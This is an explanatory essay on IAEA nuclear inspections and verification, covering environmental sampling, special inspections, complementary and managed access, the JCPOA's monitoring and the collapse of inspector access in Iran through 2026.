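After the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go anywhere. American analysts had reportedly found enriched uranium on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at nuclear sites. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads as they photographed trucks near Fallujah. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. The United States had enriched uranium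 this way for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned the method as inefficient, so few analysts had expected Iraq to try it. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, and the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement.

Iraq also set out to divert nuclear material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. Bombing interrupted the plan in January 1991, and Iraq did not disclose it until 1995.

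Governments then had to decide whether the IAEA was allowed to look for undeclared material. The standard agreement applies to "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and its negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material a state reported. Between 1991 and 1993 the board confirmed several times that the agency must check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. The IAEA had therefore gone 20 years without using an authority it already had, although some governments still occasionally question this reading.

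In 1993 the agency started a reform programme. Existing agreements allowed some of the measures, such as taking environmental samples wherever inspectors already had access. The measures that required new duties for states became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

### What inspectors can learn from dust

Handling nuclear material almost always releases microscopic particles, which spread on shoes and clothes and through the ventilation. To collect them, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth about ten centimetres square and seals the cloth in plastic bags. Inspectors put on fresh gloves for each sample, because a particle carried over from another plant could look like evidence of a violation.

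The samples go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and to others in its network. The IAEA counts 26 qualified laboratories in the network, in countries including the United States, Russia and China. It regularly has them analyse the same test material and compares their results. This makes it hard for a government that disputes a finding to blame it on one rival country's laboratory.

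Laboratories can dissolve the whole sample and measure its average composition, or they can measure particles individually. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 particles of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent and one particle of the same size enriched to 60 per cent. The average is 4.06 per cent, which would pass for ordinary fuel, but measuring the particles individually would reveal one that cannot be explained as fuel. A sphere of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains some 13 billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to count the different isotopes.

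The isotopes show how far someone enriched the uranium and whether it has been inside a reactor. The chemical form can indicate which stage of the fuel cycle it came from. With plutonium, analysts can also work out when someone last separated it from spent fuel. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so that approximately

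years since separation = 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

A plutonium sample with 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 was purified about a year ago, and one with 16 was purified about three years ago. The IAEA's laboratories are still developing a comparable way to date uranium particles.

Uranium decays so slowly that its particles last indefinitely, so whether inspectors find them depends on rain, cleaning and demolition. In 2020, inspectors found particles at Varamin in Iran, where the IAEA believes work ended in the early 2000s. Renovation often fails to remove them. In 2003, Iran denied having used uranium in centrifuge tests at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It delayed sampling for months and refitted the building, but inspectors still found enriched uranium there. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas.

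Some of the particles at Kalaye were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had secretly made material close to weapon grade. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA later compared them with parts from Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. A particle is good evidence that nuclear material, or something that had touched it, was once in a room, but inspectors need records, interviews and other samples to establish who brought it there and why.

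### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

The strongest tool in the standard agreement is the special inspection. According to the IAEA, the agency may carry one out if the information from the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency and the state must consult first. If they disagree, the agency's board can declare that access is "essential and urgent", and the state must then grant it without waiting for the dispute to be settled. In practice, if the state still refuses, the board can only report it to the Security Council.

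In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory where it had done the work, and the americium in the samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium it showed inspectors also did not match the waste it said came from the same work. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it declared, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

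Two buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex probably held waste that analysts could have used to estimate how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed. North Korea called the buildings non-nuclear military sites, but the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs that appeared to show workers burying and disguising a waste store. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both buildings, and its board declared the access essential and urgent. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April.

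North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States put off the disputed inspection for years. Inspectors never got into the buildings. The sampling had worked very well for detection, since it let inspectors expose North Korea's false declaration within months. But the demand for access meant North Korea had to choose between admitting the lie and leaving the treaty, and other governments had not agreed on how to respond if it left.

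Accounts of the IAEA's record usually count only one other special inspection, in Romania in 1992. Romania's new government had told the agency that the communist regime secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985, and it invited inspectors to check. The IAEA has never completed a special inspection against a government's will.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir el-Zour in eastern Syria that it said was a secret reactor close to completion. The IAEA had not known about it. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, by which time Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. They found particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. Syria then refused further visits to the site and to three others that the agency thought were connected with it.

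Syria had no Additional Protocol, so a special inspection was the IAEA's main remaining legal option. The United States and others discussed one publicly, but the IAEA never requested it. A second refusal, after North Korea's, might have made special inspections look useless. The IAEA's board still found Syria in breach in 2011 and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

The investigation made no further progress until 2024, when inspectors took samples at three of the related locations. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that they found many particles of processed natural uranium at one location, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into oxide. Bashar al-Assad's government fell at the end of that year, and the new government promised unrestricted access. In July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about a store the agency had not known of. Inspectors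 confirmed that the store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says that 55 tonnes had already been made into fuel rods. That is close to a full load for the reactor at Yongbyon, which US intelligence officials thought the Syrian reactor resembled.

At the bombed site, excavators uncovered a cooling system that inspectors judged consistent with a reactor's, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). News accounts differ on whether the IAEA's report said the building was a reactor or only "very likely" one. On 9 September the agency's board agreed without objection that Syria was no longer in breach, Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*.

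By the end of 2008, environmental sampling had given inspectors in Syria good grounds for suspicion, but it took another 18 years and a change of government for them to see the fuel. Syria still has no Additional Protocol, and the UK government (2026) has urged it to adopt one.

### Complementary access

Under the Additional Protocol, a state has to report much more than its nuclear material. *Above and beyond* (Chalmers and Persbo, 2015) lists fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of related equipment, uranium mines, and imports and exports among the additions. A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors would not show up in ordinary material accounting, because it may never handle uranium. Under the Protocol, the state must declare the workshop, and inspectors may visit it.

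Inspectors are not supposed to check every declared place mechanically, but the IAEA can ask for complementary access for three reasons: to make sure a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, to follow up on a gap or contradiction in what the state has reported, or to confirm that an old plant is out of use. Only the second reason implies suspicion, so accepting a visit need not embarrass the host state.

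Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. This shorter notice would have mattered at Tuwaitha, where the undeclared work was a short walk from the inspected reactors. A state could lock away documents in two hours, but it could hardly dismantle and clean a laboratory.

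Depending on the place, inspectors may look around, examine records, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. Their rights are narrower at a location the state has not declared. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the agency may name any location with 24 hours' notice, but under the Protocol it first takes environmental samples there. If the samples do not settle the question, inspectors may then look around and use radiation detectors. Sampling over a wide area to look for traces from an unknown plant would need the board's approval.

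Inspectors use complementary access dozens of times a year, while the IAEA has requested only two special inspections in its history. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access at three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them: Turquzabad, Varamin and a site the IAEA calls Marivan. The IAEA saw no point in visiting a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had razed in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) linked Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

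Iran delayed two of those visits for about seven months in 2020. The Protocol sets no deadline for settling such a dispute. The 2015 Iran agreement was meant to close that gap with a 24-day procedure.

The Protocol's biggest limit is that it is voluntary. In June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. A government planning a secret programme has a reason not to sign, although refusing makes other governments look at it more closely.

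### A managed-access visit

Inspectors sometimes want to see places that contain secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access for three purposes: to prevent the spread of information that would help others build a bomb, to meet safety or security rules, and to protect commercial secrets. The agreed arrangements must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. A state cannot put a building off limits just because it belongs to the army.

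Article 7 sets this standard but lists no techniques. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lists several, including covering equipment, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a limited number of rooms. These might be used together at a hypothetical factory where a company makes declared centrifuge rotors in one part of a 40-room building and missile casings in another. The IAEA wants to know whether anyone is also testing centrifuges with uranium in the building.

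The state may already have told the IAEA in its annual declaration that it will want managed access at this factory. The agency requests access in writing at least a day ahead, explaining why and what the inspectors plan to do. The state replies with its conditions, and the two sides work out the arrangements.

Before inspectors arrive, staff remove drawings and put sheets over the casings and the machines that shape them. The sheets hide surfaces and fine dimensions but not rough size, so inspectors can ignore any covered object too small to be a working centrifuge with its pipes. For larger objects, they may ask the host to lift one corner of the sheet or to let them hold a radiation detector against it.

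The host may also object to the instruments. A detector that records the full gamma-ray energy spectrum could reveal details the inspectors do not need, so the two sides might agree on one that shows only whether uranium is present. Workshop dust collected on swipes could also reveal the composition of a secret alloy, so the laboratory can agree to test only for nuclear material and report nothing else.

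Next, the inspectors choose which rooms to enter. Suppose they may enter eight of the 40, and the hidden test occupies two. If they choose at random, they have about a 36 per cent chance of entering at least one of those two. With 20 rooms, the chance would be 76 per cent. They can improve their chance of detecting the test by taking swipe samples from door handles, shared corridors and air ducts, since particles travel further than people expect. As with containers in a store, the host must not know in advance which rooms they will choose.

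If the host refuses access to one of the eight rooms, the visit can still succeed. At a location of this kind, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the inspectors by other means. It could offer swipes from the room's doorway and exhaust filter, delivery records, or a look through the door from an agreed position. The IAEA then decides whether this was enough. An offer to discuss the room in three months would not be enough, because the host could repaint it before then.

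Managed access can also restrict inspectors so much that their findings become less convincing. At Parchin, an Iranian military site, Iranian staff took the swipe samples themselves in September 2015 while IAEA personnel watched remotely. The agency said it could vouch for the samples, but critics argued that a suspect should not collect the evidence. The laboratory found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few for the IAEA to draw a conclusion. If inspectors had chosen the spots and taken the samples, a clean result would have been more convincing, and Iran would have revealed few additional secrets. Inspecting an AI data centre would involve the same conflict between access and secrecy.

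### The inspections that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most far-reaching access right in any global arms treaty. Any member state may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The treaty's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The host can then use managed access. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before it must let them inside the perimeter, but for most of that time they can watch vehicles leaving.

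Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, a state that suspects a test must win the support of at least 30 of the council's 51 members, which have 96 hours from the request to decide. Up to 40 inspectors would search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, starting with visual checks, radiation measurements and sensors that detect aftershocks. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each country to choose points of entry from which a team can reach any inspection area within 24 hours. Speed matters because the xenon-133 from a test loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The host can close off sensitive sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total.

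| | What it takes to start | Minimum or maximum delay | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | A request from the agency; the board can insist | No fixed period | One accepted, one refused |
| IAEA complementary access | A request from the agency | At least 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours on a site already under inspection | Dozens a year |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | 30 of 51 council votes | Inspectors arrive within 6 days of the request | None, as the treaty is not in force |
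| Chemical challenge inspection | A request from any member, unless three-quarters of the council object | At least 12 hours' notice of arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | None |

No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even though some, including the United States, have publicly accused other members of keeping chemical weapons programmes. Nobody can be sure why, but states have good reasons to hold back. The accuser has to name a site, which reveals something about what its spies or satellites have found. If the host cleans up the site before inspectors enter, they may find nothing, and the accused government can claim it has been cleared. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return, perhaps of a military laboratory that the accuser wants to keep closed. Governments have usually preferred to ask questions privately or, as with chemical attacks in Syria,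 to set up special investigations.

Supporters of challenge inspections argue that the right to request one still deters cheating, because a violator can't be sure that no one will use it. They may be right, but the deterrent presumably weakens each time an accusation doesn't lead to an inspection. The IAEA's experience suggests that how an inspection is triggered matters more than the legal strength of the right to inspect. Complementary access is legally weaker than a challenge inspection, but the IAEA can request it as part of its normal work, without a public accusation by a rival government.

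### Where the leads come from

Inspectors who may go almost anywhere still need to know where to look, so the IAEA's analysts start with what a secret programme would require. With help from experts in member states, they have defined a model undeclared plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity and a list of the equipment, skills and industry a state would need to build and run it. They sort the possible routes to a bomb into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. They then compare the state's declarations with trade data, scientific papers, news reports and commercial satellite images, including radar images, which can show a site through cloud and at night. Software collects much of the open material, and an analyst checks it.

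The most specific leads often come from governments. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named the warehouse at Turquzabad in September 2018, after Israeli agents stole Iranian nuclear archives. IAEA inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium. Iran's government has objected that the agency should not act on claims from a hostile intelligence service, especially one that may have forged them.

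This worry is well founded. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and the agency quickly established that they were forgeries. Information can also leak the other way. In the 1990s, the United States used the UN inspection commission in Iraq, which worked alongside the IAEA, to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. After that became public in 1999, any government could cite it as a reason to keep inspectors out.

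The IAEA replies that it takes no information at face value and tests what governments provide against its own inspections, samples and open sources. The IAEA (2025) says it also gave Iran detailed information on which it had based its questions. Physical checks can correct honest mistakes as well as forgeries. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that US officials told Axios in August 2026 that Syria's newly found material was yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. Inspectors instead found uranium metal, most of it already made into fuel.

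These checks largely answer the charge that the agency can be tricked into a false finding, because a forged document cannot make inspectors' samples from a warehouse contain uranium. They do less to address selective tips. Governments with powerful intelligence services can pass on true information about their enemies while withholding information about their friends. Commercial satellite images have made the agency less dependent on these governments, but they cannot show which of a thousand ordinary warehouses to visit.

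## The 2015 Iran agreement and the loss of access that followed

Satellites can rarely pick out a secret plant in an ordinary building, but the plant still needs uranium, machines and imported parts. The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let inspectors monitor all three. Iran negotiated the agreement with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring, and the others lifted nuclear-related sanctions in return. The main commitments took effect on 16 January 2016. By November 2026, the power plant at Bushehr was the only Iranian nuclear facility that inspectors could still enter.

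### Every tool in one country

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) limited Iran to operating 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, at the Natanz enrichment plant for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, stockpile more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, or keep nuclear material at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, describes the aim as a "breakout time" of at least a year, meaning Iran would need at least that long to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

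Inspectors had the right to enter every part of the Natanz and Fordow plants daily on request. Between visits, electronic seals and online enrichment monitors kept sending readings to IAEA workrooms at the sites. Iran had installed more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz before the agreement. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, it moved about 11,000 of them into monitored storage. It could remove one only to replace a machine whose failure the IAEA had confirmed.

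Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and give them long-term visas. It would generally admit inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which excluded Americans.

Iran promised to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek its ratification by late 2023. It also accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. Under the older rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

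The measures had different expiry dates. The table shows when some of them would have ended if the agreement had survived.

| Measure | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Limits on enrichment level and stockpile, daily access, procedure for disputed sites | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
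| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The monitoring cost little compared with what was at stake. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of its work under Iran's Additional Protocol and the JCPOA at 10.4 million euros a year, nearly half of it from voluntary contributions, although Iran had by then stopped much of the monitoring. The parties agreed that nothing in the JCPOA should set a precedent for other states, so negotiators of a later regime could copy its methods but not cite them as an accepted norm.

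### Why inspectors watched the supply chain

A secret plant that started from natural uranium would need about six tonnes of it to produce one significant quantity at weapon grade. Iran therefore had to let the IAEA track all the ore concentrate it produced or imported. Inspectors could confirm that the concentrate went to the declared conversion plant at Isfahan. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to open a secret mine or take concentrate that inspectors were monitoring, and then convert it somewhere other than Isfahan.

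The plant would also need centrifuges. Each has a rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins about a thousand times a second. Some designs join several tubes with flexible rings called bellows, which help the rotor pass through speeds at which it would otherwise shake itself apart. Few workshops can make these parts precisely enough. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, which inspectors could count and number. It also declared the machines that made them and let the agency monitor those machines continuously. If the machines had made 1,000 tubes and inspectors could find only 900, Iran would have had to explain the difference, even if inspectors knew of no secret plant.

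The JCPOA set up a procurement channel for imports. A government whose companies wanted to sell listed nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran had to submit a proposal to a working group of Iran and the six powers. The group had up to 30 working days to decide, and one objection was normally enough to stop the sale. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the group's favourable recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. The IAEA could then visit the places where Iran used the specialised nuclear items, and the exporting state could check on the dual-use ones.

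The channel made illegal purchases easier to recognise. If a government discovered that Iran had bought listed carbon fibre for its nuclear programme outside the channel, it did not also have to prove that the fibre was for a secret plant. But the Council resolution behind the channel was due to expire in October 2025, more than ten years before the monitoring of rotors was due to end.

Watching several steps helps even if inspectors watch each one imperfectly. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each of four secret activities: diverting ore, converting it to gas, making rotors and importing parts. If the chances are independent, inspectors will notice at least one activity about 76 per cent of the time.

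This reasoning assumes that the country must carry out every step in secret. A government that hid centrifuges before the first inventory would not need a secret rotor workshop, and one that could divert enriched uranium from a declared store would not need a secret mine. The JCPOA therefore combined supply-chain monitoring with a low limit on the enriched uranium stockpile and frequent checks at the declared plants.

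### The 24-day clock

Suppose that, while the agreement was in force, the IAEA suspected that Iran was testing centrifuges in an undeclared warehouse. The agency would first explain its concern and ask for clarification. The JCPOA set no deadline for this stage. If the answers did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, giving its reasons. That request would start a time limit.

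For the first 14 days, Iran and the IAEA would try to settle the matter. Iran could offer an alternative to a visit, such as records or samples, and the agency would have to consider the offer promptly. If they had not reached a satisfactory arrangement by then, the dispute would go to the Joint Commission, in which Iran, the six powers and the EU had one vote each.

The commission had until day 21 to decide what Iran must do. It could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight, so Iran had no veto. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had three more days, until day 24, to comply.

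If Iran still refused, another participant could start the general dispute procedure, which took up to 35 days unless the parties extended it. That participant could then notify the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue lifting them. A single Western veto was therefore enough to restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not stop it. From the request for access to the return of sanctions, the process could take 89 days.

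Critics argued that 24 days was too long. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, warned that Iran could remove small equipment and refit the rooms before inspectors arrived. The Obama administration replied that uranium traces would survive a clean-up, as they had at the Kalaye workshop in 2003. Iran would also have struggled to remove a plant with thousands of centrifuges, along with its pipes and power supply, without satellites detecting the work.

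The administration's reply was convincing for work with uranium, but the JCPOA also banned weapons work that can be done without it, including computer modeling of nuclear explosions and certain experiments with conventional explosives. A team could move a computer in an hour, and an explosives test without uranium would leave no uranium particles for inspectors to find. Inspectors would have needed documents, interviews or intelligence to prove such work, and a shorter deadline would have helped only a little.

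Defenders also pointed out that 24 days was better than the open-ended delays possible under the ordinary Additional Protocol. But by the time Iran held up two visits in 2020, the United States had left the JCPOA. That left four Western votes, one short of the required majority, so the Western members would have needed support from Russia, China or Iran.

Military sites caused a separate dispute. Before the agreement, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said he would not allow foreigners to inspect them. The JCPOA did not exempt these sites, but it barred access requests aimed at interfering with military activities. Iran could have used this wording to contest a particular request, although the Joint Commission would still have had the final vote.

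### The dispute over expiry dates

Opponents of the deal objected that Iran could simply wait for the limits to expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington research group, noted that some limits on centrifuge research would end after eight years, although an earlier framework had promised at least ten. Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year, breakout time might shrink almost to zero.

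Defenders replied that Iran's safeguards agreement had no expiry date, and that the Additional Protocol would continue if Iran ratified it. Inspectors would therefore keep much of their access after the limits ended. But access is less useful when a country needs only days or weeks to make bomb material. If inspectors detect a two-week breakout on its third day, other governments have 11 days to respond, whereas the original limits would have given them most of a year.

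The strength of this objection depends on what would have replaced the agreement. The expiry dates were a serious concession if the alternative was a permanent deal with equally strict inspections, but if there would otherwise have been no deal, ten or more years of limits were better than none. Iran's later expansion of its nuclear program supports the defenders on this point, but it cannot show what Iran would have done after 2031 under the agreement.

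### How Iran cut monitoring after 2018

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the agreement's limits. Trump objected to the expiry dates and the lack of limits on Iran's missiles. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed the limits one by one. It had stated in the agreement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, in whole or in part.

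Iran continued to allow the JCPOA's monitoring after it stopped observing the agreement's limits. In December 2020, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to reduce that monitoring. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring measures. Inspectors could still visit declared plants under the safeguards agreement and measure the enriched uranium there, but they could no longer track the production of centrifuge rotors or uranium ore concentrate.

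At first the gap could be repaired, because the IAEA's cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement and Iran promised to store the recordings and hand them over if the other parties revived the agreement. Two months later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the agency's cameras. Inspectors never recovered all of that camera's recordings.

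In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. From then on, Iran had no new recordings to hand over from the places those cameras had covered. The agency put cameras back in some centrifuge workshops in 2023, but Iran did not let it see the recordings.

Inspectors kept measuring Iran's declared uranium until June 2025, so the IAEA's estimate of the stock at that time is precise. But by then, its information about how many centrifuges Iran had made was more than four years old.

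### Strikes, war and a short-lived memorandum

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of the unexplained uranium traces. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

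Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published a Persian version of the confidential report that the IAEA sent to its board and the Security Council on 13 November 2026. According to this version, the agency suspended inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons at the end of June 2025. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

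Some inspections resumed, though Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed facilities. The IAEA inspected Bushehr on 27 and 28 August (IAEA, 2025). On 9 September, Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for returning to the other sites. According to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, Grossi told the board that Iran had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran by November.

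Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used the JCPOA's procedure to bring back UN sanctions, which returned in late September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful. On 20 November, the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on the location, quantity and form of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

In early 2026, the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran refused the agency's request for access. On 27 February the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency suspended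 its inspections for a second time. Over the following weeks, the attacks hit several nuclear sites, including a heavy-water plant at Khondab.

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. It left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as one option. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said the memorandum required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until there was a final agreement. The two positions were partly compatible. The agency needed access to supervise dilution, but dilution belonged to the final agreement, so neither side had to resolve the difference. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran did not admit inspectors to the Tehran research reactor or a nearby laboratory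 when the agency asked to visit.

On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the first referral of Iran in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any new measures.

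At the board's November meeting, Grossi proposed gradual technical steps towards the return of inspectors. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported. Fighting continued that week, and American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island the day before Grossi spoke, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 21 November, Araghchi called giving up Iran's enriched uranium a "red line". On 29 November, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspections would have to wait until the IAEA condemned the strikes.

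### What inspectors no longer know

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since. The Straits Times reported that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. The agency does not know how much the attacks destroyed or buried, or whether Iran has moved or further enriched the rest.

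| Place | Last inspection | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | September and October 2026 | Little; inspectors checked the fuel |
| Undamaged facilities in Tehran | Autumn 2025 for most | Changes since then |
| Natanz and Fordow | Before the June 2025 strikes | Surviving centrifuges and uranium |
| Isfahan tunnel complex | Before the June 2025 strikes | How much of the stored uranium is still there |
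| New Isfahan enrichment plant | Never | Exact location, whether it works, whether it holds uranium |

Some news accounts counted only one inspection visit to Iran since June 2025, but the IAEA's reports list several.

By June 2026, the IAEA had declared that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium at the bombed sites, according to Shafaq News. New cameras would not restore it, because they could not show what happened in the 17 months or more before they were installed.

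If Iran opened every site tomorrow and inspectors found only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. The gas could have leaked from broken cylinders, it could be under rubble, or someone could have driven it away. Inspectors could search for contamination, dig out the tunnels and compare Iran's records with satellite images. They might be able to account for most of the loss, but a few kilograms could stay in doubt for years, as plutonium did at Tokaimura even though that plant had not been bombed.

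Iran's centrifuges are even harder to account for than its uranium. Inspectors can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with a good figure from June 2025, but they have no such figure for centrifuge rotors. If Iran shows them 3,000 centrifuges, they need to know how many it made after February 2021 and how many the attacks destroyed to judge whether those are all it has. Purchase records for steel and carbon fibre, interviews with workers and wear on the machine tools could narrow the range. All of this would require Iran's cooperation, and if Iran had hidden centrifuges, it would have a reason to supply false records.

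These two gaps make each other worse. A secret plant with 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges would need more than a year to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium. With about 50 kilograms of the 60 per cent stock, 500 of these centrifuges could do it in roughly six or seven weeks, not counting setup time. The smaller plant would need no mine, no conversion plant and few imports, so monitoring those would not reveal it. The stock is also easy to move, since it would fit in a few dozen cylinders, each about the size of a diver's air tank.

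None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and make a weapon, and it denies any intention of doing so. But neither Iran nor its accusers can settle the matter with evidence the other side would accept.

### Who is responsible for the loss

Iran blames the loss of access on the attacks on its nuclear sites. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran had admitted inspectors to Natanz and Fordow until Israel and the United States bombed the sites. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become legally unenforceable and practically impossible.

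Western governments reply that Iran's failure to cooperate began before the war. Iran had years to explain the uranium traces behind the non-compliance finding. It also produced hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, for which it had no convincing civilian use. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

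Each side is right about part of the record. The United States left an agreement that Iran was keeping, but Iran then chose to remove cameras that posed no threat. The attacks of 2025 stopped the inspections, and the damaged sites would have been dangerous to enter for some time. But danger does not fully explain Iran's later refusals, because Iran let inspectors into Tehran facilities in autumn 2025 and into Bushehr during the 2026 war.

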